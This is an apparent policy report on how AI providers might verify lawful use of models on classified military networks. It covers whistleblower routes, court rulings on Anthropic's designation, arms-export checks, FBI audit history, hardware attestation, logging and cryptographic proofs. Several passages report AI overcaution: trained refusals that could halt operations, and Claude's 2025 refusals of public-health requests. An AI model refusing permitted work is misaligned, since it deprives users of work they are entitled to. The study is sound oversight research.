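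The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors report an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the agency head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee may approach the committees directly after giving notice and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

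That Act may not help the OpenAI engineer, because it covers contractors of agencies such as the NSA, and OpenAI's agreement excludes those agencies. If she works with an Army command, she would probably have to rely on another law, 10 U.S.C. 4701. It bars defence contractors from punishing employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to members of Congress, inspectors general and some other officials. According to the Department's contracting rules, this protection creates no new right to disclose classified information, so she would still have to make sure that the person she told could lawfully receive the details.

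A breach of a usage policy also may not qualify as an "urgent concern", which can be a flagrant abuse or a violation of law but not a difference of opinion about public policy. If government lawyers had approved the use of the location data, officials could call the engineer's complaint a policy disagreement. In 2019, the acting director of national intelligence relied on the definition when he initially withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. An inspector general had found the complaint credible and urgent, but Justice Department lawyers said it didn't meet the definition.

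Her own company may be the hardest to inform. A company with a facility clearance must have at least one cleared senior manager, but federal rules let contractors share classified information among their cleared staff only as far as the contract work requires. Telling that manager so the company can decide whether to cancel the contract may not qualify. The executive order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal a violation of law, but breaking a company's policy isn't necessarily illegal, so that ban may not apply.

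A contract could solve part of this problem in advance by naming two or three cleared executives who may receive reports of violations and specifying which facts are unclassified, such as the monthly number of alerts. It could also let those executives send uncleared colleagues an agreed message, for example that a serious problem under a particular clause remains unresolved. The board could then end the contract without learning what had happened, though it would have to trust the few people who knew.

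If the Department disputed the cancellation, the company might be unable to defend its decision in court. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two contractors fighting the cancellation of a stealth aircraft contract said the government had withheld information they needed to build the plane. The Supreme Court ruled that if state secrets prevent a court from hearing a plausible defence like this one, the court should generally leave both sides where they were before the lawsuit. An AI provider might therefore be able to stop work but not recover money the Department owed it.

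Going public is the most dangerous option. Two federal laws, 18 U.S.C. 793 and 798, each carry up to ten years in prison for revealing certain defence or communications secrets to people who aren't entitled to them. Neither has an exception for disclosures in the public interest, and prosecutors charged Snowden under both.

### Two rulings on Anthropic's designation

The Department used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so two courts reviewed its decisions. On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 was unlawful. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The court held that the law is aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

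The court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. It doubted that officials had feared sabotage, partly because Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had also written the risk assessment, although the Department's rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only the claim that the Department couldn't trust Anthropic.

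On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. The majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. It assumed Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to Bot Mutiny, but said the definition depended on what the company did, which included training restrictions into Claude.

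Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the free speech claim because it found that the Department had acted over the contract term, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

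In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive, subversive acts, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". She thought Congress never meant the law to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated different threats.

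The two rulings interpret statutes with different definitions, so both interpretations can be right. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's conclusions under the narrower law. The courts disagree more sharply about why the Department acted. The San Francisco court found that the Department was punishing criticism, while the appeals court thought it was responding to the refusal of a contract term.

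The appeals court's decision may not be final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the same panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force for now.

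### Whether the rulings discourage providers from looking

Neither court decided whether a provider may monitor a classified network, but both rulings affect how risky it would be for a provider to ask questions. The San Francisco ruling offers some protection, because the court said that a technology supplier does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions", even if the questions make the Department doubt its trustworthiness. But the Department can avoid that ruling by designating a supplier under the 2018 law, and challenges to those designations go to the appeals court in Washington. That court counted the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation in the Department's favour, because the dispute left the Department uncertain whether the model would perform as needed. A provider that noticed something suspicious in its logs would have to start a similar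 conversation about how its model was being used.

The trade group CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), says the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern is reasonable. The 2018 law's definition includes people who "extract data" and actions that "surveil" a product's use. Those words are presumably meant for spies, but a hostile official might apply them to a provider that collects logs. A contract that permits monitoring would help the provider's defence, though Anthropic's restrictions were in its contracts too.

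Anthropic's lack of access also helped it legally, because it defeated the claim that the company might interfere during an operation. A provider running a live safety stack, especially one that could block answers, couldn't make the same defence.

The government may also fear that a provider would object to more uses if it could see more of them. The government's lawyer told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

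However, having no access didn't protect Anthropic in the appeals court. The majority was concerned about restrictions that stop a model from working, and a monitor that only records activity can't stop the model. So a provider could offer to remove some of the refusals trained into its model in return for permission to read the logs. The Department would get a more dependable model, and the provider would be more likely to detect violations but less able to prevent them.

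Monitoring could also reduce the unpredictability that worried the judges. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic was able to help fix Claude's refusals of public health requests in 2025 once it knew about them, but on a classified network it depends on users to report such problems. A provider that could read refusals on that network might correct them before they disrupted an operation.

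OpenAI's agreement shows that the Department will at least sign a contract promising a supplier some control over monitoring. The rulings give other providers a reason to negotiate for read-only access before they sign, when they would lose only the contract if the Department refused. Asking later is riskier because the request may look like an objection to something the Department is already doing. Even before signing, a provider that insists on access has to consider what happened to Anthropic, which lost much more than one contract when it held out for its terms.

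## Written assurances, inspections and government audits

A provider that can't read the logs could rely on others to check how the model is used. The customer could sign a statement about its use, inspectors could visit, or the government's own auditors could read the logs. The United States has used these methods for decades to monitor both the foreign armies that buy its weapons and its own intelligence agencies.

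### What a signed assurance is worth

A customer assurance is a customer's signed statement about how it will use, or has used, a product. For a classified model, a senior official might certify each year that no project on the network had used it to track Americans. The Department of War has already given OpenAI an assurance of this kind, affirming that its intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement.

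A signature makes it clear who is responsible if the statement is false, and makes it harder for the customer to claim later that it misunderstood the ban. It can also prevent honest mistakes, because an official who has to sign may first ask the lawyers what each project is doing. But a customer that is breaking the ban will usually sign too. If the provider thinks there is a one in ten chance of a violation, and expects every compliant customer and nine in ten violators to sign, a signature lowers that chance only to one in eleven.

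A written assurance benefits the company more than it benefits the public. If a journalist later exposes a violation, the company can say that its customer deceived it, so it has some reason not to check any further.

The consequences of a false assurance depend on who can punish the person who signed it. In the arms trade, the usual document is an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will receive the weapons and promises not to pass them on without permission. For more sensitive arms exports, the State Department requires the foreign buyer and any intermediary to sign one, and it can also require the buyer's government to sign. A person who wilfully lies in an application for an arms export licence faces up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department, which controls exports of less sensitive goods, imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025 for violations of all kinds,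 according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*.

Those penalties mainly threaten companies and individuals. Prosecutors can't readily put a foreign defence ministry on trial, so the main sanction is to stop selling it weapons. An AI provider could likewise cancel a ministry's contract. A court martial could in principle convict a military officer who knowingly signed a false official statement, but the military would decide whether to bring the case.

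### How the United States checks exported weapons

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks weapons that American companies sell abroad under licence. The department's arms trade policy office runs it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Officials may check a buyer before granting the licence, before the goods leave, or after they arrive.

In fiscal 2025, the department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Of the closed cases, 27 percent were unfavourable, down from more than a third the year before. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases, up from 32. In 29 cases, officials had damaging information about a foreign party or considered the party unreliable. In 20, they couldn't confirm the order or its delivery,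 and in nine they couldn't confirm that the foreign party existed. Five cases involved insecure storage.

This doesn't mean that a quarter of exported weapons are diverted, because the department chooses many of its checks by comparing licence applications with a watch list of about 295,000 names. It reviewed 173,514 matches that year, or about 445 for each check it began. The reasons also provide little information about how buyers use the weapons. Some of the damaging information may have concerned past misuse, but the other reasons concern whether the buyer is genuine and whether the goods are where they should be.

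Refusals are still useful to the State Department because it can deny a licence without proving anything. A provider could likewise decline to sign a contract with a customer that refuses. Once the model is on the customer's machines, the customer has much less to lose by refusing.

The Department of War's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons that the US government itself transfers to other governments. Officials at US embassies must check at least one American-supplied item each quarter, usually during other work. For the most sensitive items, DSCA, the agency that manages these transfers, requires storage-site inspections and serial-number inventories. One official told auditors that he always checked the seals on missile containers and looked for tampering if a seal was broken.

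These inspections can show that a missile is still in its container, but not whether a buyer has used other weapons for a forbidden purpose. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) repeats GAO's 2022 finding that Golden Sentry was not designed to identify such misuse. As of September 2024, officials were still working on a study of the programme in response. As early as 2000, GAO's *Foreign Military Sales* found that the Department had not effectively carried out a requirement for its staff to observe how foreign governments used American weapons.

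The Department has said that monitoring the operational use of transferred weapons is "not feasible" because of the number of weapons, a lack of staff, and the danger and difficulty of getting into war zones, according to a letter from three senators in Vote Smart's *Warren, Sanders, Lee Call on Departments of Defense and State*. In Ukraine, according to The Washington Times (2024), it let Ukrainian officials report on sensitive weapons that its own staff couldn't observe, so it was relying on Ukraine's assurances for those weapons.

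Even when officials learn of possible misuse, they often fail to establish what happened. The Defense Department did conclude that American-supplied jeeps had been used to intimidate US embassy officials in Guatemala. But in its review of Central America, GAO found that neither the Defense Department nor the State Department had recorded most allegations of this kind.

By February 2025, DSCA was tracking 158 incidents worldwide that might have broken transfer agreements. Foreign governments had reported 15 of these themselves, and 12 came from news or social media. For 76 of the incidents, the tracker had no information on the status or findings of the State Department's investigation. One official did not remember a report that an American military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation, although the case was still open after five years. Since 2019, the State Department has reported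 three violations to Congress.

In another case, officials suspected a foreign government of using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department decided this was not a violation because the sales agreement hadn't clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. A provider whose contract bans "mass" surveillance without defining "mass" could fail to establish a violation for the same reason.

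The seller's interests can also weaken monitoring. GAO examined 12 incidents closely and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the partners involved while the incidents were under investigation. A Department official said that embassy staff might keep quiet about poorly secured night vision devices to avoid harming relations with the partner. A company that depends on a large customer would probably find it even harder to press for answers than these inspectors, who work for a superpower with a legal duty to monitor its weapons.

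### Why a model is harder to inspect than a missile

Finding the licensed copy of a model on the right server does not show that there are no other copies elsewhere, because a model is a file and copying it leaves the original unchanged. Inspectors can account for missiles more easily. Each missile has a serial number and can be in only one place, so if an army fires one, the next inventory will be one missile short.

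The model file also does not change with use. An office could use a model to translate repair manuals in the morning and compile dossiers on protesters in the afternoon, and an inspector that evening would find the same file. A digital equivalent of a tamper seal would show only whether someone had moved or altered the model, and an office can use a model for surveillance without doing either.

Weapons often leave public evidence, such as bomb fragments that a journalist can photograph, but secret surveillance usually doesn't. Unlike a rifle, however, software runs on a machine that can record every use. An inspection of a model is therefore useful mainly if the inspector can read those records.

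### How auditors found improper FBI searches

The US government has audited records of this kind for years. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual court order. The agencies also collected messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners. FBI staff could search part of this collection for an American's name only if specific facts made the search likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Congress banned most searches for evidence of a crime in 2024. The name alone didn't show whether a search was lawful, just as a request to a model doesn't show on its own whether the use is allowed.

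Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division check these searches. They receive the FBI's search logs every week but can't log in to the search systems, according to the department's inspector general in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). When a log isn't enough to explain a search, the lawyers ask the FBI's internal auditors or the person who ran it for more information. They must report violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the rules for the searches.

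For several years, the lawyers found no significant problems. From about 2016, they found a growing number of improper searches, many by staff who had misunderstood the rules. In 2018, the court held that the FBI's practices were inconsistent with the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI changed its procedures, but in 2020 and 2021 the lawyers still found improper searches for people arrested around the 2020 protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

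Many violations came from batch jobs, in which one person searches for a long list of names with a single justification. The lawyers traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batch jobs from 2019 through 2021. About 9.4 percent of the searches they reviewed from 2021 failed the legal standard. The rate fell to 3.1 percent in 2022 and later to below 1 percent.

Serious problems therefore took about eight years to come to light, and at least another six to bring under control. One reason was that the FBI and the lawyers auditing it often disagreed about what the law required. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes an earlier inspector general's report that found substantial delays in telling the court about violations. Until 2019, the FBI also didn't require staff to record why they were searching for an American, although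 the CIA and NSA did. At first, FBI staff could choose a reason from a menu, but the court doubted that these choices were very informative. Since 2021, staff have had to explain each search in their own words.

The FBI made other changes too, some ordered by the Justice Department or Congress. The table shows them next to the estimated number of searches for Americans. The 2025 figure comes from Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

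| Year to November | Searches for Americans | What the FBI changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Created an internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Left section 702 data out of searches unless the user asked for it; required a lawyer's approval for large batches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Required the deputy director's approval for searches on politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Set penalties for repeated careless searches; required a lawyer's approval for every batch |
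| 2024 | 5,518 | Required a lawyer's approval for almost every search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Began moving its internal audit office into another division |

Most of the jump in 2021 came from one investigation of foreign hackers. Searches were still more than 99 percent lower in 2024 than in 2020.

In April 2024, Congress also required the Justice Department to audit every search that the FBI labelled as a search for an American. Over the next year, its lawyers reviewed 9,089 of these searches, including repeats, and found 127 improper. Only 18 of those lacked a sufficient factual basis, and another 37 failed the legal standard because someone had mistyped a search term.

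Much of this success depends on honest labels. The lawyers also examined 10,667 searches that the FBI had labelled as searches for foreigners, and found that 64 were for Americans. Most of these were mistakes, but in an earlier case an employee deliberately labelled a search for an American as foreign to see the results without writing a justification.

The logs were also incomplete. In August 2024, the lawyers learned of a filter in the main search system that let users pick out particular people's messages. They decided that using the filter counted as a new search, but the system had never logged its use. They had the FBI switch the filter off until the system could do so, but nobody could check the earlier searches. The lawyers had periodically found similar problems by watching FBI staff at work, which suggests that reading logs is not enough.

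Several officials also worried that the audits led FBI staff to avoid useful searches because of the paperwork and the fear of discipline. Some staff reportedly decided that the "juice is not worth the squeeze". Nobody has measured how many useful searches this prevented, and many earlier searches should never have happened.

The FBI has much weaker information where it relies on staff to report their own breaches of policy. GAO (2026) reported that the bureau did this for assessments, a type of early inquiry, and the FBI acknowledged that self-reporting probably missed some breaches.

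The search audits show that people can find prohibited surveillance on a secret system if they have both the logs and the authority to ask questions. Even government lawyers with security clearances often couldn't judge a search from the log alone, and a provider would have the same trouble judging a prompt.

### Whether the auditors are independent enough

The lawyers who audit the FBI work for the attorney general, who also oversees the FBI. The court is independent, but it learns about violations mainly from those lawyers. If the attorney general ordered an illegal programme, the lawyers would have to report their own boss to the court.

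Other watchdogs have become weaker since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one for the Department of Defense, without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the plaintiffs. In October, when DOJ OIG (2025) released its review of the FBI's searches, an acting inspector general was in charge. Dan Bongino, the FBI's deputy director at the time, had refused an interview. The inspector general chose not to compel him, mainly because Bongino had held the job for only about a month of the period under review.

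Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. That left one member, too few for the board to vote. The board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) is therefore a staff report that a full board never approved. It concludes that the FBI's compliance has been high.

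That conclusion may be right, but it has less independent support than it appears to. The inspector general's team relied on the Justice Department lawyers' judgments and didn't examine individual searches. The board's staff cited the inspector general's report. The 98.9 percent compliance rate in the government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) also comes from searches that the lawyers reviewed. If those lawyers had become too lenient, all three reports could overstate compliance.

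The FBI's most sensitive searches, those connected with politics, the media, religion and similar subjects, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the board's staff. The increase may have a good explanation, such as foreign threats against politicians, but the public has to rely on the auditors to find out.

The FBI's internal audit office is also understaffed. During the inspector general's review, its national security unit had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen vacancies. The legal requirement to audit every search for an American was due to end by April 2026, though the inspector general recommended that the Justice Department continue the audits. Section 702 itself expired on June 12, according to McKinney (2026), in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* Shortly before, a dispute over Bill Pulte's appointment as acting director of national intelligence had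 threatened a vote to extend it, according to CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026). The director's office helps oversee the searches. In November, two senior Democrats were still trying to renew the law, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

Auditors inside the government can be useful. The Justice Department's lawyers reported embarrassing FBI violations under presidents of both parties, and they revealed far more than an AI provider is likely to learn about a classified network. But most of those violations were careless mistakes that the FBI's leaders had reason to correct, so the reports are much weaker evidence that auditors would expose a programme the leaders wanted to hide.

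### What an audit of model logs would need

To audit a classified model, government auditors would first need a rule that they have a duty to enforce, so the Department would have to adopt the bans as its own policy. It would also have to define them more precisely, because the FBI and its auditors argued for years over one legal standard, and "mass surveillance" is vaguer than that standard.

The auditors would need complete logs of each project's prompts, answers, attached files and tool calls. Risk scores like those Claude Gov records could help them decide where to start, and logs signed by the hardware could make it harder for an office to delete entries unnoticed. The auditors should also watch people use the system, in case it has an unrecorded function like the FBI's filter.

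Before a project began, its manager would have to state in writing whose data it would use and under what legal authority. For an automated system that sends the same type of request thousands of times, a lawyer could approve the template once, much as FBI lawyers approve batch jobs. The auditors could then compare the statement with the project's files and question the manager about any mismatch. For targeting projects, the auditors would also need the records of the software that approves attacks.

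Auditors couldn't read every prompt. If staff on GenAI.mil write 4 million prompts a month, as assumed earlier, their yearly total would be about 5,000 times the number of FBI searches that the lawyers reviewed one by one. A random sample would probably miss rare violations. In the earlier example of a million sessions with 20 prohibited ones, auditors who read 10,000 sessions at random would have about an 18 percent chance of seeing any of the 20.

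A better plan would be to examine every project whose manager declares that it uses Americans' data or selects targets, then sample the rest for false declarations. Auditors could review a few hundred projects a year in some depth. Offices that found the audits burdensome might move their work to a model that kept no logs, so the same rules would have to cover every model on the network.

The auditors should report to people besides the officials who run the projects. They could send their full findings to the relevant committees of Congress and give the provider an unclassified summary of how many projects they examined, how complete the logs were, and whether they found a breach of either ban. The provider would learn the main results without seeing any secrets, though it would have to trust the auditors. Its contract could at least let it withdraw if the audits stopped or the government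 dismissed the auditors without explanation.

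## Proof from hardware of what software is running

An auditor who reads a classified model's logs needs to know that the logs are complete. The FBI's search logs, for example, were incomplete. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what a machine is running, could give an auditor or a provider evidence that a particular model and logging program were running together.

### How a machine proves what it is running

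Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the general scheme, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9334. An "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" checks the evidence, and a "relying party" acts on the result. For a classified model, the attester would be the customer's server and the relying party would be the provider. The check has four steps:

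1. **Measuring.** When the server starts, code that the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory runs first. Before starting the next program, it computes that program's hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The next program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the model and its classifier, so no program vouches for itself.
2. **Signing.** The chip signs the list of hashes with a secret key that never leaves it. The manufacturer supplies a certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
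3. **Comparing.** The verifier checks the signature, then compares each hash with an approved value. The provider can compute the approved values for its own model and classifier before it delivers them.
4. **Checking freshness.** The verifier has to rule out an old statement that someone has saved and sent again. It can send the machine a random number, called a nonce, which the chip includes in what it signs.

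The hashes have to cover settings as well as programs. Otherwise an administrator could raise the score at which the classifier sends an alert without changing the classifier's hash. Google has agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request, and hashing the settings would at least prevent anyone from loosening a filter without Google's knowledge.

A routine security patch to the operating system changes a hash, so a legitimate server will fail the check until the verifier has the new approved value. The hashes are computed as the software loads, so they may not reveal that an intruder later took over a program through a bug.

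### Getting the statement out of an air-gapped site

With no network connection, the nonce has to enter and the signed statement has to leave by controlled transfer. Suppose the provider generates a nonce on March 1, the chip signs it on March 4, and the customer's security staff release the statement on March 20. The provider then knows only that the chip signed between March 1 and March 20. The hashes may be older, because the machine could have measured its software at its last restart, weeks earlier.

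A monthly statement of this kind shows little about the rest of the month, since the customer could restart the server with different software on March 5. To make such restarts detectable, the measured software could log its own restarts and tie the log to a hardware counter that can only go up. An unexplained jump in the counter would then appear in April's statement.

Another option is to keep time inside the site. A trusted clock would be simplest, but Birkholz and colleagues note that in many protected environments the only clock is outside the protection. They also describe "epoch IDs", which a separate device sends out at regular intervals and the chip includes in its statements. If the device issued a new ID every hour, an auditor could date each log entry to within an hour or so, but the provider and the customer would have to agree on who built and maintained the device.

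Perfect records would not remove the delay. If a prohibited use begins on March 5, the day after the signing, and the next statement follows the same schedule, the provider hears nothing until April 20, 46 days later, which is too late to stop an attack.

The customer may also object to the contents. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker could learn from a detailed statement which software versions a machine runs, including any with known weaknesses. The "passport" arrangement they describe would help. A verifier inside the site examines the full evidence and issues a signed result, much as a passport office examines a birth certificate and issues a passport. Only the result has to leave the site. The provider would have to trust the verifier, though the verifier could first attest its own software to the provider.

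### What the signature proves

If every check succeeds, the provider knows that a genuine chip on this machine loaded this model, with this classifier switched on and set to this threshold. Anthropic cannot see Claude Gov's monitoring, so this would be new information for it.

The signed statement would not show the purpose of any request. An analyst with a file of phone locations could reconstruct the movements of everyone in an American city on a server that passed every check, and the statement would be the same as if the analyst had spent the day translating repair manuals. The hashes don't show whether a broker sold the data or a court ordered its release. They also don't show whether the model's answer went to a person or a weapon, unless the software that received it also runs on measured machines.

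The statement also doesn't cover other machines. A provider can partly solve this by encrypting the model and releasing the key only to a machine that has passed the check. Birkholz and colleagues describe this use for manufacturers who want to protect their models from customers. The customer then can't run that model on any machine without the classifier, but could still run a competitor's model or an open-weight one.

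If the key expires every month, the provider can switch the model off by declining to renew it, which is the power the Department of War accused Anthropic of having. A key that never expires would remove that power, but the customer could then keep using an outdated classifier indefinitely.

### A classifier that releases only a count

Attestation is more useful when the software it covers produces information worth reporting. In one possible design, a classifier runs beside the model inside the customer's network, scores every session and writes each score to a log that stays on site. Once a month, the machine signs a short report with the number of sessions, the number of alarms and a fingerprint of the log, and the customer sends it to an auditor both sides have agreed on.

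*Attestable Audits* (2025) comes closest to this design. It proposes loading a model, an auditor's test program and the test data into protected hardware, which runs the tests and signs the results for a public registry. This keeps the model hidden from the auditor and the tests hidden from the developer. But the tests measure how a model behaves on prepared questions, and detecting prohibited uses would require monitoring real use.

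Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, which makes later changes detectable. If someone rewrites entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. Correcting that copy changes the hash of entry 501, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 502, and so on to the end of the log. The last hash therefore depends on every entry, and once the auditor holds the last hash from April, the auditor can tell if anyone rewrites April's entries. The customer could still destroy the log, but it would then be unable to produce the entries behind a hash it had already released.

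A hash chain can't reveal that a request was never logged, so the same measured program should receive each request, record it, and only then pass it to the model.

The parties would learn different things:

| Party | What it learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whether its model and classifier ran unaltered all month, and the auditor's conclusion | The prompts, the users and their projects |
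| Customer | Everything in its own files, and the totals it releases | Which sessions raised alarms, if the log encrypts the scores |
| Auditor | The number of sessions and alarms, and whether the log is intact | What any alarm was about, until the customer lets the auditor read the entries |

Encrypting the scores would stop an office from learning which wording sets off the classifier. It would also stop the Department's own lawyers from acting on an alarm, so the contract might give the lawyers access to the scores but deny it to the offices they check. The totals can be sensitive too, because a sudden rise in sessions might reveal that an operation is about to begin. Rounding the totals or delaying their release would reduce that risk.

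This design meets the first of the four conditions for detection, but only for requests that pass through a measured machine. Someone outside the Department receives a report of a few numbers, which a security officer can read in full before release.

Proof from hardware doesn't help with the second condition, because the classifier makes the same mistakes inside protected hardware as outside it. If project managers had to declare the source of their data, the log could at least record their declarations so that nobody could change them later without being noticed.

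The third condition is the hardest to meet with a count of alarms alone. In the earlier example of a million sessions, the classifier raised about 5,000 false alarms and 18 true ones. Even if false alarms occurred at random, at a rate the auditor knew exactly, their number would typically vary by about 70 from month to month, so the auditor couldn't distinguish a month with 18 true alarms from a month with none. It would take roughly 200 extra alarms to stand out, and a change in the office's lawful work could easily produce that many.

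The count is more useful as a check on completeness. If the report lists 5,018 alarms, an auditor who visits the site knows there are 5,018 entries to account for, and the customer can't hide or replace any of them. The auditor could ask for the files behind 200 alarms chosen at random. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours and give about a 52 percent chance of opening at least one of the 18 true alarms, compared with 18 percent for reading 10,000 sessions at random.

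The fourth condition applies again when an auditor opens those files, because the auditor needs a clearance and the customer's consent. But the design requires the customer to disclose less. A customer that would never let a provider search its prompts might agree to release three numbers a month and let a cleared auditor, perhaps from the government, read 200 entries.

### What protected hardware costs

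Signed hashes would be of little use if an administrator could alter the classifier in memory after the machine had measured it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory, and the AI chip blocks outside access to its own memory, so the person who runs the machine cannot read or change the contents of either. Cloud customers usually buy this protection against the cloud company, but here it would protect the provider's classifier from the customer's administrators.

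Physical possession of the hardware weakens the guarantee, and in an air-gapped deployment the customer has it.

Speed used to be another objection. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) ran several language models on one NVIDIA H100, a chip from 2022, swapping them in and out of its memory. The chip did 45 to 70 percent more work with the protection turned off. Swapping models like this is demanding, but a government office that runs many models on a few servers might need to do it.

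On newer chips, the slowdown can be much smaller. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on the same eight-chip server. With protection on, a model with 229 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) ran about 1.5 percent slower on four B200 chips and about 3 percent slower on all eight. Standard software that hadn't been adjusted for the protection could lose 30 to 40 percent of its performance. Training models of about 40 billion parameters was 10 to 13 percent slower.

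*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found larger losses of 13 to 27 percent on the similar B300. Although the percentages differ, both studies found that the chips calculate as fast as before and that most of the lost time goes on passing data and commands through encrypted channels. Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of the loss in one test by changing one software setting. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Employees of confidential computing companies wrote both studies, and Yin and Wang's headline figures come from single runs, so the exact percentages matter less than the agreement about where the time goes.

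Neither study tested whether the protection holds against an attacker. Yin and Wang found a gap in what the signed evidence covers. In a server with several B300s, switches carry data between the chips, and whoever operates the server also runs the program that manages the switches. The evidence doesn't yet identify that program or show how it has set up the connections, so a provider could verify each chip without fully knowing how the customer had connected them.

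Model size also limits this protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) noted that on H100s it worked only for a single chip. It now works across eight chips, but Asad and Grunseid left out models that run on several servers at once. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 verification researchers, describes current confidential computing as generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total.

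### Proofs that don't depend on a trusted chip

The methods above rely on the chip's manufacturer to build secure chips and guard its keys. A cryptographic proof of computation removes that dependence. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without listing them. The machine that runs the model then generates a mathematical proof that the committed model produces a given answer from a given prompt. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof, and a false proof has practically no chance of passing. If the proof is also "zero-knowledge", it reveals nothing about the weights.

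These proofs have improved quickly. The table compares four systems.

| System | Model | Cost of proving | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB |
| Sampled proofs (2026) | 7 billion parameters | Milliseconds | About 3.4 MB |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times the normal computing time | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
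| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times the normal cost per chip | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |

A token is a word or part of one. The first two rows come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Its method saves time by recording the whole calculation in a tree of hashes and revealing only a small part of it. The person checking sees a few of the model's weights and internal values, and gets a weaker guarantee because most of the calculation stays unchecked.

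Sable (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of a reply for about 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request. It isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable is intended for auditors of open-weight models.

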